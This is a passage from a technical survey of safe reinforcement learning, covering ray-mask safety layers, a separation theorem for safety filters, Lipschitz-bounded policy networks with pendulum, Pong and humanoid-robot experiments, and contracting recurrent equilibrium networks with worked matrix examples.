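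Markgraf and colleagues recommend the plain environment version as a strong baseline, and an improved in-policy version when the higher return justifies the extra computation. A later paper, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes the in-policy approach and trains through a HardNet-Cvx layer with constraints from barrier functions.

### Analytic gradients and the ray mask

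Some simulators are differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how an action changes later rewards instead of learning this from samples. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) adds safety layers to this kind of training. Treating the projection as part of the environment does not avoid aliasing here, because the algorithm differentiates through the environment, including the projection.

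They therefore also use the ray mask, which Stolz and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let c be the centre of the safe set and e the unit vector from c towards the raw action y. Along this direction, let D_y be the distance to y, D_safe the distance to the edge of the safe set, and D_all the distance to the edge of the full action range. The ray mask returns

z = c + (D_y/D_all) · D_safe · e.

This radial method maps the full range of raw actions into the safe set, so distinct raw actions stay distinct and every safe action remains reachable. Walter and colleagues prove that its Jacobian has full rank wherever it is differentiable, except in a tiny region around the centre. Schneider and Kuhn point out that radial methods that pull only unsafe outputs back to the boundary, such as RAYEN, lose the gradient along the ray.

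The ray mask has a drawback, because it also moves actions that were already safe. To reduce this effect, Walter and colleagues propose a hyperbolic version, which replaces D_y/D_all with tanh(D_y/D_safe)/tanh(D_all/D_safe). In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u at x = 4.5, the full range is from −1 to 1, the safe range is from −1 to −0.4, and the centre is −0.7. The three maps then give:

| Map | Result for unsafe action 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Result for safe action −0.5 |
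|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Linear ray mask | −0.488 | 0.18 | −0.665 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | −0.4002 | 0.0013 | −0.525 |

The hyperbolic version changes the safe action much less, but it removes almost all of the gradient at the unsafe action. Full rank therefore guarantees only that the gradient isn't exactly zero. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a map that limits how fast actions change. The map's slope falls with the cube of the raw action's size, so the method penalises large raw actions.

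Walter and colleagues also try adding a distance loss to either map. Another variant replaces the ray mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, which is faster and doesn't weaken the gradient. But if the best action is unsafe, this variant converges to the point where the line from that action to the centre crosses the boundary, which may not be the best safe action.

The ray mask needs a centre, which can take a lot of computation to find when the designer specifies safe states instead of safe actions. One method finds it by solving an optimisation problem that fits a simple shape inside the set of safe actions. Another method, which takes less computation, projects the unsafe action to the boundary of the set, continues in the same direction to the far side, and takes the midpoint.

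Walter and colleagues ran experiments on a pendulum, a quadrotor and energy management, with ten seeds each. They report that training with these safeguards matched or exceeded the performance of unsafe training. Among the unsafe baselines, analytic gradients produced the best policies for the pendulum and the quadrotor, but did substantially worse than PPO on energy management, probably because that task is noisy. The average returns exclude runs that never converged, which the paper counts separately, so the averages alone overstate reliability.

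*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, uses different maps for acting and for training. An exact QP corrects the action the robot executes, but gradients are computed with a penalty of weight κ in place of the hard constraint. With one constraint, the gradient along the constraint normal a is then divided by 1 + κ instead of vanishing, so κ = 9 leaves 10% of it.

### The separation theorem

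A safety filter is any rule that replaces unsafe actions, whether by projection or by switching to a fallback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. This addresses the concern that a filter might rule out the best policy even if training works perfectly.

Their definition starts from a set of failure states. Let Ω* be the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe if the next state is certain to be in Ω*. A perfect filter always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

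The theorem has three parts. If training starts in Ω*, the system never leaves it. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is part of the environment. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then running that policy with the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof of the last part uses the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value V(x) as the maximum over actions of r + βE[V(x′)]. In the filtered environment, the maximum is over the filter's outputs for all raw actions. These outputs are exactly the safe actions, since the filter returns only safe actions and leaves each of them unchanged. Both problems therefore have the same Bellman equation, and because β < 1, it has only one bounded solution, so their optimal values are equal. Aliasing doesn't change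 this result, and even a filter that replaced every unsafe action with a single safe fallback would have the same optimum.

### Testing the theorem's premises

Most practical filters are more restrictive than the theorem requires. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, suppose |x| > 6 counts as failure. Then Ω* is the earlier interval from −5 to 5. If the reward is x, the best safe policy holds the state at 5 and earns 5 per step. A filter that keeps the state between −4.9 and 4.9 to allow for small errors limits the reward to 4.9 per step, however long training continues.

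Barrier conditions can also block safe actions far from the boundary. A robot with direct speed control that starts 2 metres from a wall could drive at 2 m/s and stop at the wall after 1 second. Under the condition v ≤ pd with p = 1, the robot is still at least 1.3 centimetres away after 5 seconds and never arrives. The Lyapunov layers of the previous section similarly exclude some stabilising policies. The theorem covers neither kind of layer, so it doesn't rule out a loss of performance from their restrictions.

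The definition also requires certainty about the next state, so the disturbances must have a known bound. If the noise in the example were normally distributed, every action would have some chance of taking the state outside any bounded interval, so Ω* would be empty and no perfect filter would exist.

The convergence claim is also conditional, since it covers only methods with known convergence proofs, such as Q-learning with a table of values, and requires that the filtered environment still allow enough exploration. Deep reinforcement learning generally lacks such proofs. On Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, plain A2C failed, while A2C with a distance loss succeeded under the same projection. Since the projection allowed the successful policy, the difference came from training.

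Oh and colleagues tested their theory on two simulated driving tasks with five seeds each: reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. They compared two approximate filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and with CPO, which limits expected safety costs. One filter used a learned estimate of each state's safety. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car safely slowed almost to a stop.

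The simulation-based filter had no violations. The learned estimate had some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of both baselines, and on the circling task the simulation-based filter gave the highest return and the fastest learning.

These results show that filtering can help training, but they don't confirm that the filters leave the best achievable return unchanged. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The simulation-based filter rejects any safe action from which its particular fallback can't stop within 100 steps. The best possible return on these tasks is also unknown, so a filtered policy that beats plain SAC may still be below it.

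*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a network to estimate how safe a state is and a one-step model to predict how an action will change that estimate. If the model is wrong, the projection can move the action in the wrong direction, so the paper adds a version that estimates safety directly from the state and action. This version doesn't need the separate model, but its guarantee still depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate.

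## Lipschitz-bounded policies

Safety layers rely on the policy receiving the true state. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which has to stay between −5 and 5, a state of 4.9 requires an action of −0.88 or lower. If the sensor reads 4 instead, the layer allows any action up to 0.2, and the next state can be 6.08. A Lipschitz bound on the policy limits how much a wrong reading can change the action. Several kinds of neural network satisfy such a bound for every θ.

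### What the bound promises

In symbols, the Lipschitz bound γ defined earlier requires a policy π to satisfy

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ γ|x − y| for all inputs x and y.

The smallest such γ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. If the sensor reports x + v instead of x, the action changes by at most γ|v|, whether v is random noise or the worst error an attacker could choose. With γ = 4, an error of length 0.11 changes the action by at most 0.44. Some policies instead score each of a few discrete actions and take the highest-scoring one. The difference between two scores has Lipschitz bound √2·γ. If γ = 10 and the best action leads by 5, no error shorter than 5/(10√2) ≈ 0.35 can change the choice.

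A Lipschitz bound γ rules out abrupt decisions. With γ = 4, the output can't switch from −1 to 1 unless the input changes by at least 0.5. But the bound does not restrict which states the system reaches. A policy that always applies full throttle has a Lipschitz constant of zero and can still drive a car into a wall.

Clipping actions to a fixed interval preserves a policy's Lipschitz bound, because it never moves two actions further apart. Limits that depend on the state can break the bound. In the opening example, a policy held at the limit u = 5 − 1.2x changes its action 1.2 times as fast as the reading changes, however small the network's γ is.

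### The small-gain theorem

A Lipschitz bound implies stability if the rest of the loop doesn't amplify signals too much. Let ‖x‖ be the square root of the sum of |x|² over the first T steps. The rest of the loop has gain G if ‖x‖ ≤ G‖u‖ + c for every sequence of actions and every T, where c depends only on the starting state.

For example, the stable system x⁺ = 0.5x + u has a gain of at most 2, because the triangle inequality gives ‖x‖ ≤ |x₀| + 0.5‖x‖ + ‖u‖, and therefore ‖x‖ ≤ 2‖u‖ + 2|x₀|.

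Now suppose the policy has Lipschitz bound γ and π(0) = 0, which a designer can ensure by subtracting π(0) from the output. With sensor error v, the action satisfies ‖u‖ ≤ γ‖x‖ + γ‖v‖. Substituting this into the gain inequality gives

‖x‖ ≤ (Gγ‖v‖ + c)/(1 − Gγ), provided that Gγ < 1.

This is the small-gain theorem for the loop. The right side depends on T only through the sensor error, so without sensor error the sum of |x|² stays finite over an infinite run and the state goes to zero. In the example, every policy with γ < 0.5 gives a stable loop, so a network that enforces γ = 0.4 for every θ always stabilises the loop. The theorem also limits the effect of sensor errors, which contribute at most 4‖v‖ to ‖x‖ at γ = 0.4 and at most 0.25‖v‖ at γ = 0.1.

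Delays don't affect the argument, because delaying a signal doesn't increase its norm. The loop with γ = 0.4 stays stable even if the policy receives every reading ten steps late.

The theorem is conservative because it does not account for the direction of the action. In the example, the policy u = −x gives x⁺ = −0.5x, which is stable, but its γ of 1 is twice the theorem's limit. Some excluded policies are fragile, though. With a one-step delay, u = −x makes the state oscillate forever.

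An unstable system has no finite gain, so the theorem can't apply to it directly. A small γ can also make stabilisation impossible. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, two states at distance d are at least (1.2 − γ)d apart one step later. If γ < 0.2, this distance grows under every policy in the class, so none of them stabilises the system. A designer can avoid this by first adding a fixed controller. The controller −0.7x turns the system into x⁺ = 0.5x + u, and the theorem then applies to a learned term with γ < 0.5. Policies with memory need a bound on whole sequences of inputs and outputs, which recurrent equilibrium networks can provide.

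### Bounding the linear layers

A feedforward network alternates linear layers, which compute Wx + b, with an activation function σ such as ReLU or tanh. Computing its exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, as Wang and Manchester note, so constructions enforce an upper bound instead. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Common activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so they don't increase the bound. If every ‖W‖ is at most 1, multiplying the output by γ gives a network with bound γ.

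Spectral normalisation divides a trainable matrix V by its spectral norm, giving W = V/‖V‖. W preserves length only in the direction that V stretches most, and this direction may differ between layers. For example, diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) both have norm 1, but their product shrinks every vector tenfold. A deep network built this way can therefore have a Lipschitz constant much smaller than its bound.

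The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, rescales each column of V separately. It uses W = VD, where D is diagonal and

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

In each row of the symmetric matrix D⁻² − VᵀV, where D is diagonal, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite, so VᵀV ⪯ D⁻². It follows that WᵀW = DVᵀVD ⪯ I, which gives ‖W‖ ≤ 1. The formula requires no matrix inverse, and training tends to make W nearly orthogonal.

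A Cayley layer makes W exactly orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. It starts with any square matrix P and forms the skew-symmetric matrix S = P − Pᵀ, which satisfies Sᵀ = −S. The weight matrix is

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

I + S is always invertible because the eigenvalues of S are imaginary or zero. Since I − S and I + S commute, WᵀW = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S)(I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ = I. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the formula produces every rotation except the one by 180 degrees. Extended versions of the formula handle rectangular matrices and convolutions, the sliding filters that image networks use.

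### The Sandwich layer

Even with orthogonal weights, the product of norms can be a loose bound, because it treats each linear layer separately from the activation next to it. Consider a policy that increases its action with slope 1 and then holds it at full power:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The ramp network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1) both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. If both norms must be at most 1, a ramp built from these two hidden units can have a slope of at most ½.

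Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer avoids this loss by bounding the weights and the activation together:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and [A B] is semi-orthogonal, meaning AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended Cayley transform produces A and B from unconstrained matrices, and each diagonal entry of Ψ is the exponential of an unconstrained number. One such layer represents the ramp when Ψ = I, B is the column (1, 1)/√2, and A has columns (1, −1)/√2 and zero.

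The layer is 1-Lipschitz because σ has slopes between 0 and 1. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv be the resulting difference before the activation and Δz the difference after it. For each hidden unit, Δzᵢ = sᵢΔvᵢ with sᵢ between 0 and 1, so Δzᵢ² ≤ ΔzᵢΔvᵢ. Multiplying this inequality by Ψᵢᵢ², adding over the units and writing q = ΨΔz gives

|q|² ≤ qᵀΨΔv = √2 qᵀBΔx.

The output changes by Δg = √2 Aᵀq. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, we have |Δg|² = 2|q|² − 2|Bᵀq|². With w = √2 Bᵀq, the previous inequality becomes |q|² ≤ wᵀΔx, and therefore

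|Δg|² ≤ 2wᵀΔx − |w|² = |Δx|² − |Δx − w|² ≤ |Δx|².

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √γ gives a bound of γ. The matrix Ψ changes the shape of the activation without affecting the bound. With tanh, for example, Ψ sets the level at which each unit saturates.

The Cayley transform requires matrix inverses during training. After training, the designer can convert the network to ordinary weights and biases, so the policy doesn't need a solver when it runs, unlike most of the projection layers described earlier.

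### What the parameterisation covers

The matrix test behind Wang and Manchester's completeness theorem is a linear matrix inequality. For a network W₁σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ with one hidden layer, it asks for a positive diagonal matrix Λ that makes the matrix with block rows

(γI, −W₀ᵀΛ, 0), (−ΛW₀, 2Λ, −W₁ᵀ) and (0, −W₁, γI)

positive semidefinite. Deeper networks have a longer version of the same pattern. As with the stable matrices earlier, writing H = RRᵀ makes H positive semidefinite, so the difficulty is to choose R such that H has the required zeros. Building the blocks of R from ΨA and −ΨB achieves this, because ΨAAᵀΨ + ΨBBᵀΨ = Ψ² is diagonal. As noted earlier, the resulting weights are exactly those that pass the test.

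The ramp passes with γ = 1 and Λ = I. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But it fails the test for any γ below 2, because the test allows both units to have slope 1 at the same input, which never happens in this network. The parameterisation with γ = 1 therefore excludes these weights. It can still represent the same function on a bounded interval, because ReLU(x + c) − c also returns x there if c is large enough.

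Without an activation function, the Sandwich layer reduces to the matrix 2AᵀB. Wang and Manchester prove that this form covers every matrix with norm at most 1, including all the weights the three simpler constructions can produce. In one dimension, A = cos φ and B = sin φ give 2AB = sin 2φ, which takes every value from −1 to 1.

One experiment measured how much of its bound each construction uses by training networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters to fit a square wave, whose jumps push every network towards its steepest permitted slope. With γ = 10, the steepest slope found by a search was 94% of the bound for Sandwich layers, 64.5% for Cayley layers and 47.9% for AOL layers. With γ = 1, the Sandwich network reached 99.9% of its bound, although the product of its spectral norms was about 65.9.

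The looser constructions also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With about 48 million parameters, the Sandwich network classified 57.5% of the images correctly, compared with 52.2% for Cayley and 31.6% for AOL. With small adversarial changes to the pixels, the figures were 48.5%, 42.5% and 26.5%. However, in a comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every construction except AOL was more accurate on clean images than a network without a bound, as long as γ wasn't too small.

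Transformers need a different construction because of their attention layers, which replace each input with a weighted average of all the inputs. In a simple one-dimensional version, input i gives input j a weight proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). For the inputs −10, 0 and 10, the middle output is 0. Raising the middle input to 0.01 raises its output to about 0.67, a slope of 67. This slope grows with the square of the outer inputs, so standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. A designer must either restrict the inputs or change the attention formula.

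### Swinging up a pendulum

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests whether these bounds make policies trained by reinforcement learning more robust. The first task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy for this task switches the torque abruptly between its limits, so a Lipschitz bound should reduce performance.

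They trained ten policies for each setting with PPO, comparing ordinary networks with Sandwich networks of similar size. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary networks and reused them for the Sandwich networks, which if anything favoured the ordinary ones. They averaged each test over 1,024 random starting states. One test delayed the sensor readings, and another added errors to the policy's input that an attacker with full knowledge of the simulator had optimised to lower the reward.

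Without disturbances, the test reward was −153 for an ordinary policy and −157 for a Sandwich policy with γ = 4. In the plotted runs, the ordinary policy could not hold the pendulum upright under a delay of 0.1 seconds or an attack of size 0.11. The Sandwich policy held it upright in both cases, with small oscillations under attack. Robustness declined steadily as γ increased, but γ = 3 was too restrictive and reduced performance even without disturbances.

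The bound guarantees only that the attack changes the network's output by at most 0.44. It doesn't prove that the pendulum stays up, because the upright position is unstable and the small-gain theorem doesn't apply. The evidence for stability comes from the simulations.

### Playing Pong from images

The second task was the Atari game Pong, in which the policy sees grayscale images and moves a paddle. The score is the difference in goals, up to 21. Barbara and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with the four Lipschitz constructions, using four training runs per setting and 20 games per policy. The table gives the steepest slope that a search found, the average score without disturbances, and the smallest disturbance that made the policy lose, either random noise or an attack, which is a deliberately chosen error of limited length.

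| Layer | γ | Steepest slope found | Score | Noise needed to win | Attack needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 20 | 7.62 | −9.28 | – | – |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
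| Cayley | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |

Spectral normalisation and AOL never produced a winning policy with γ at or below 20. Pong doesn't require a steep policy, since the Sandwich policies with γ = 5 won easily with a steepest measured slope of 4.16. The spectrally normalised policies with γ = 20 were steeper and still lost. Slow training may partly explain the failures, since the spectrally normalised and AOL networks learned much more slowly than the ordinary network even at large γ.

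At γ = 10, the Cayley policies used more of their bound than the Sandwich policies but scored lower and were less robust. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of networks that Sandwich layers can express. At γ = 20, however, the Cayley policies withstood larger attacks than the Sandwich policies.

These attack sizes are measurements and don't certify robustness, because a better attacker might succeed with a smaller disturbance. The game isn't differentiable, so the attacker maximised the change in the policy's output at each frame instead of minimising the score.

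### Walking on a real robot

Spectral normalisation can still be useful when a flat policy is good enough for the task. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) applied it to TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The policy set the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times per second. Policies trained in simulation often learn rapid torque changes that real motors can't follow, which makes the robot vibrate.

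Shin and colleagues normalised every layer and multiplied the last one by a coefficient λ, which sets the Lipschitz bound on the average action. They estimated each spectral norm with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1, and the bound holds only approximately for each θ.

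In simulation, λ = 0.2 gave the smoothest successful policy. The motion was jittery at λ = 1, and the policy failed to learn at λ = 0.1. The main alternative was a gradient penalty, which adds a term to the loss when the policy responds too strongly to its input. The penalty discourages steep policies but doesn't guarantee a bound. It also used about 19 GB of GPU memory, compared with 12 GB for spectral normalisation.

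On the real robot, the policy without any smoothing vibrated and couldn't walk. Both the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation produced stable walking without visible vibration in three five-second tests. When the robot walked forward, the average change in torque between steps was 7.4 with spectral normalisation and 16.3 with the penalty. But the policy with spectral normalisation followed the commanded speed less accurately, with errors 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as with the penalty across the three tests. The robot's joints also moved more slowly under this policy, so some of the smoothness may have come from moving less than the command required.

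### Verified regions for three layer types

Lipschitz bounds also make it easier to verify a policy after training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains a policy and a Lyapunov function together, using a Lipschitz network for each. A verifier then checks the Lyapunov conditions on one box of states at a time. The method assumes known dynamics with a bounded disturbance.

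A known Lipschitz bound lets the verifier cover a whole box with one evaluation. If V has bound 1, its value at the centre is 0.5, and every point in the box is within 0.3 of the centre, then V is at least 0.2 throughout the box. Wei and colleagues also derive limits on the network's curvature, which give much tighter estimates on small boxes. On a cart-pole, the check that V decreases took about 13 seconds with these limits, but didn't finish in four hours without them. For a robot arm with eight states, the check took about 9.5 hours even with the limits.

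A successful check produces an invariant set around the equilibrium. Within this set, the state settles in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium rather than at the equilibrium itself, because the disturbance never stops. The table gives the average share of the state space that the verified set covered.

| Layer type | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 59.5% | 5.34% |
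| Cayley | 61.3% | 5.30% |
| Sandwich | 73.8% | 5.40% |

The more expressive layer gave a clearly larger region on the pendulum but made almost no difference on the cart-pole. All three did much better than the linear quadratic regulator, which covered 23.3% on the pendulum and 0.19% on the cart-pole. These regions come from verifying particular trained networks, and the Lipschitz bound alone doesn't guarantee them.

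The policies also needed large Lipschitz bounds, 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart-pole. Wei and colleagues chose bounds that matched or slightly exceeded the norm of the linear regulator's gain matrix, so that the policy could act strongly enough to stabilise the system. With a bound of 84, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the force on the cart by up to 0.84. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements before they reach the policy, but their verification doesn't include a filter, which would add its own memory and delay.

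## Recurrent equilibrium networks

A policy has memory if its output depends on past sensor readings as well as the latest one. Memory lets a policy smooth its readings, but many policies need it because their sensors don't measure the whole state. If a cart has a position sensor but no speed sensor, the policy has to work out the speed from successive positions. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best controller in this situation generally depends on earlier measurements.

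A recurrent neural network (RNN) stores a vector m as its memory and updates it with each new reading r. This makes the policy itself a dynamical system, so its memory can be unstable even if the system it controls is stable. Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, have a stable memory for every θ.

### Contraction

Keeping the memory within bounds is not enough, because a tiny difference in its starting value can still have a lasting effect. When r is zero, the one-number memory m⁺ = tanh(2m) + r stays between −1 and 1, but it settles near 0.96 if it starts at 0.01 and near −0.96 if it starts at −0.01. A policy with this memory could keep choosing opposite actions in the two cases indefinitely. Manchester and colleagues point out that larger RNNs can even be chaotic, with nearby memories moving apart quickly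 while staying within bounds.

Contraction rules out both problems. Suppose two copies of a network start with memories a and b and receive the same inputs. The network is contracting if there are constants K > 0 and α between 0 and 1 (with α < 1) such that

|mᵗ(a) − mᵗ(b)| ≤ Kαᵗ|a − b|

at every time t, where mᵗ(a) is the memory at time t after starting from a. The constant K allows the distance to grow for a while before it shrinks. For linear networks, contraction is the same as ordinary stability. For nonlinear ones it is stronger, because the two copies must converge under every input sequence, including inputs that never appeared in training.

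### Incremental integral quadratic constraints

Contraction compares runs with the same inputs, but a faulty sensor changes the inputs. Let Δr and Δy be the differences between two runs in input and output. An incremental integral quadratic constraint (IQC) with matrices Q, S and R requires

Σ (ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔrᵀSΔy + ΔrᵀRΔr) ≥ −d(a, b),

where the sum runs from time 0 to any later time. The number d(a, b) ≥ 0 depends only on the starting memories and is zero when they are equal.

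The choice of Q, S and R determines which property the network has. With Q = −I/γ, S = 0 and R = γI, two runs that start with the same memory satisfy Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ²Σ|Δr|². This is a Lipschitz bound on whole sequences, which the small-gain theorem requires for policies with memory. With Q = 0, S = I and R = −2νI, two such runs instead satisfy ΣΔrᵀΔy ≥ νΣ|Δr|². This is incremental passivity, and many robot controllers rely on passivity for stable contact with their surroundings.

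For the memoryless network y = kr, the Lipschitz bound requires |k| ≤ γ, which limits the size of the response. Passivity requires k ≥ ν, which fixes the direction of the response but sets no upper limit on its size. A third choice, Q = −2ρI, S = I and R = 0, requires k to lie between 0 and 1/ρ.

### A layer that feeds itself

A REN with n memory states and k neurons has the equations

m⁺ = Am + B₁w + B₂r + b₁

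v = C₁m + D₁₁w + D₁₂r + b₂

w = σ(v)

y = C₂m + D₂₁w + D₂₂r + b₃,

where the activation σ acts on each neuron separately and has slopes between 0 and 1. When the network is a policy, r is the measurement and y is the action.

The unusual term is D₁₁w, which makes the neurons' inputs depend on their outputs in the same time step. If c stands for C₁m + D₁₂r + b₂, the network has to find a w that satisfies

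w = σ(D₁₁w + c).

Such a w is an equilibrium of the process that repeatedly feeds w back into the right side while c stays fixed, which explains the network's name.

An equation of this kind can have no solution or several. For one ReLU neuron with D₁₁ = 2 and c = 1, no w satisfies w = ReLU(2w + 1). If c = −1 instead, both w = 0 and w = 1 satisfy w = ReLU(2w − 1), so the network's output is ambiguous. With D₁₁ = 0.5 and c = 1, the only solution is w = 2. For one neuron, the equation has exactly one solution for every c whenever D₁₁ < 1, because w − σ(D₁₁w + c) then increases with w and crosses zero once.

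For several neurons, it is sufficient that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

positive definite. To see why there can't be two solutions, let Δw be the difference between them. The difference in the neurons' inputs is Δv = D₁₁Δw. As in the proof for the Sandwich layer, the slopes of σ give Δwᵢ² ≤ ΔwᵢΔvᵢ for each neuron. Multiplying by the entries of Λ and adding gives Δwᵀ(2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ)Δw ≤ 0. The matrix is positive definite, so Δw must be zero. An earlier paper by Revay, Wang and Manchester proves that a solution also exists.

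In an acyclic REN, D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal. Each neuron then depends only on earlier neurons, so a computer can evaluate the neurons in order without solving an equation. An ordinary feedforward network has this form, with its layers stacked in w and the weight matrices between hidden layers placed just below the diagonal of D₁₁.

### The contraction LMI

Take two copies of a REN with the same inputs, and let Δm, Δv and Δw be the differences between them. The inputs and biases cancel, which leaves

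Δm⁺ = AΔm + B₁Δw and Δv = C₁Δm + D₁₁Δw.

To prove contraction, we need a quadratic function of Δm that falls at every step. Searching for this function and the weights together produces products of unknown matrices, as in the robust-control design earlier. Revay and colleagues remove the products by multiplying the first equation by an invertible matrix E and the second by Λ. Writing F = EA, G = EB₁, J = ΛC₁ and L = ΛD₁₁, we get

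EΔm⁺ = FΔm + GΔw and ΛΔv = JΔm + LΔw.

The LMI requires the matrix H with block rows

(E + Eᵀ − P, −Jᵀ, Fᵀ), (−J, 2Λ − L − Lᵀ, Gᵀ) and (F, G, P)

to be positive definite for some symmetric matrix P. Every unknown now appears linearly.

The proof that this implies contraction starts from the fact that (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P) is positive semidefinite. Expanding it gives EᵀP⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − P, so H stays positive definite when EᵀP⁻¹E replaces its top-left block. By a standard result on block matrices (the Schur complement), the top-left part formed by the first two block rows and columns then stays positive definite after we subtract [F G]ᵀP⁻¹[F G]. Multiplying this smaller matrix on both sides by the vector (Δm, Δw), and writing V(Δm) = ΔmᵀEᵀP⁻¹EΔm, gives

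V(Δm) − V(Δm⁺) > 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw)

unless Δm and Δw are both zero. The right side is never negative, again because of the slopes of σ, so V falls at every step. Both sides are quadratic, so V falls by at least a fixed fraction each time and the distance shrinks exponentially.

The top-left block of the same LMI also guarantees that E is invertible, and its middle block, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ, guarantees that the neurons' equation has exactly one solution.

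### Reading the weights off a free matrix

The direct parameterisation starts from a matrix that already satisfies the LMI. Let X be any square matrix with 2n + k rows, and let

H = XᵀX + εI,

with a small ε > 0 as before, so H is positive definite for every X. Splitting it into blocks of size n, k and n and comparing them with the LMI gives

P = H₃₃, F = H₃₁, G = H₃₂, J = −H₂₁ and E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃ + Y − Yᵀ),

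where Y is any n × n matrix, which cancels in E + Eᵀ. For the middle block, the entries of Λ are exponentials of free numbers and L = Λ − ½(H₂₂ + Z − Zᵀ), where Z is any k × k matrix. For an acyclic REN, Λ is instead half the diagonal of H₂₂, and L is minus the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal.

The weights are then A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹G, C₁ = Λ⁻¹J and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹L. The remaining weights and the biases don't affect contraction, so they can take any value. Together with X, Y, Z and the numbers that determine Λ, they make up θ.

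This map can produce every REN that satisfies the LMI. The constant ε excludes none of them, because multiplying E, F, G, J, L, Λ and P by the same positive number changes H but not the network.

Every REN in this class also has some finite Lipschitz bound, though it may be large. Enforcing a chosen γ requires extra terms in H. In the simplest case, D₂₂ = 0, and

H = XᵀX + εI + (UUᵀ + TTᵀ)/γ,

where U stacks the blocks 0, −ΛD₁₂ and EB₂, and T stacks C₂ᵀ, D₂₁ᵀ and 0. The products ΛD₁₂ and EB₂ are now the free parameters. A linear network with one memory state shows the effect. If EB₂ = b and C₂ = c, then E is at least (b² + c²)/(2γ), so an input pulse of size 1 changes the next output by |cb|/E ≤ 2γ|bc|/(b² + c²) ≤ γ. A smaller γ enlarges E, which weakens the input's effect on the memory.

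### One state and one neuron

With n = k = 1, X is a 3 × 3 matrix. Let its rows be (1, −1, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1). This X is invertible, so XᵀX is already positive definite and we can leave out ε. Then H has rows

(2, −1, 2), (−1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 6).

Reading off the blocks gives P = 6, F = 2, G = 1, J = 1 and E = ½(2 + 6) = 4. If we choose Λ = 2, then L = 2 − ½ · 2 = 1. The weights are A = 0.5, B₁ = 0.25, C₁ = 0.5 and D₁₁ = 0.5, so with ReLU and no input or bias the network is

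m⁺ = 0.5m + 0.25w, where w = ReLU(0.5m + 0.5w).

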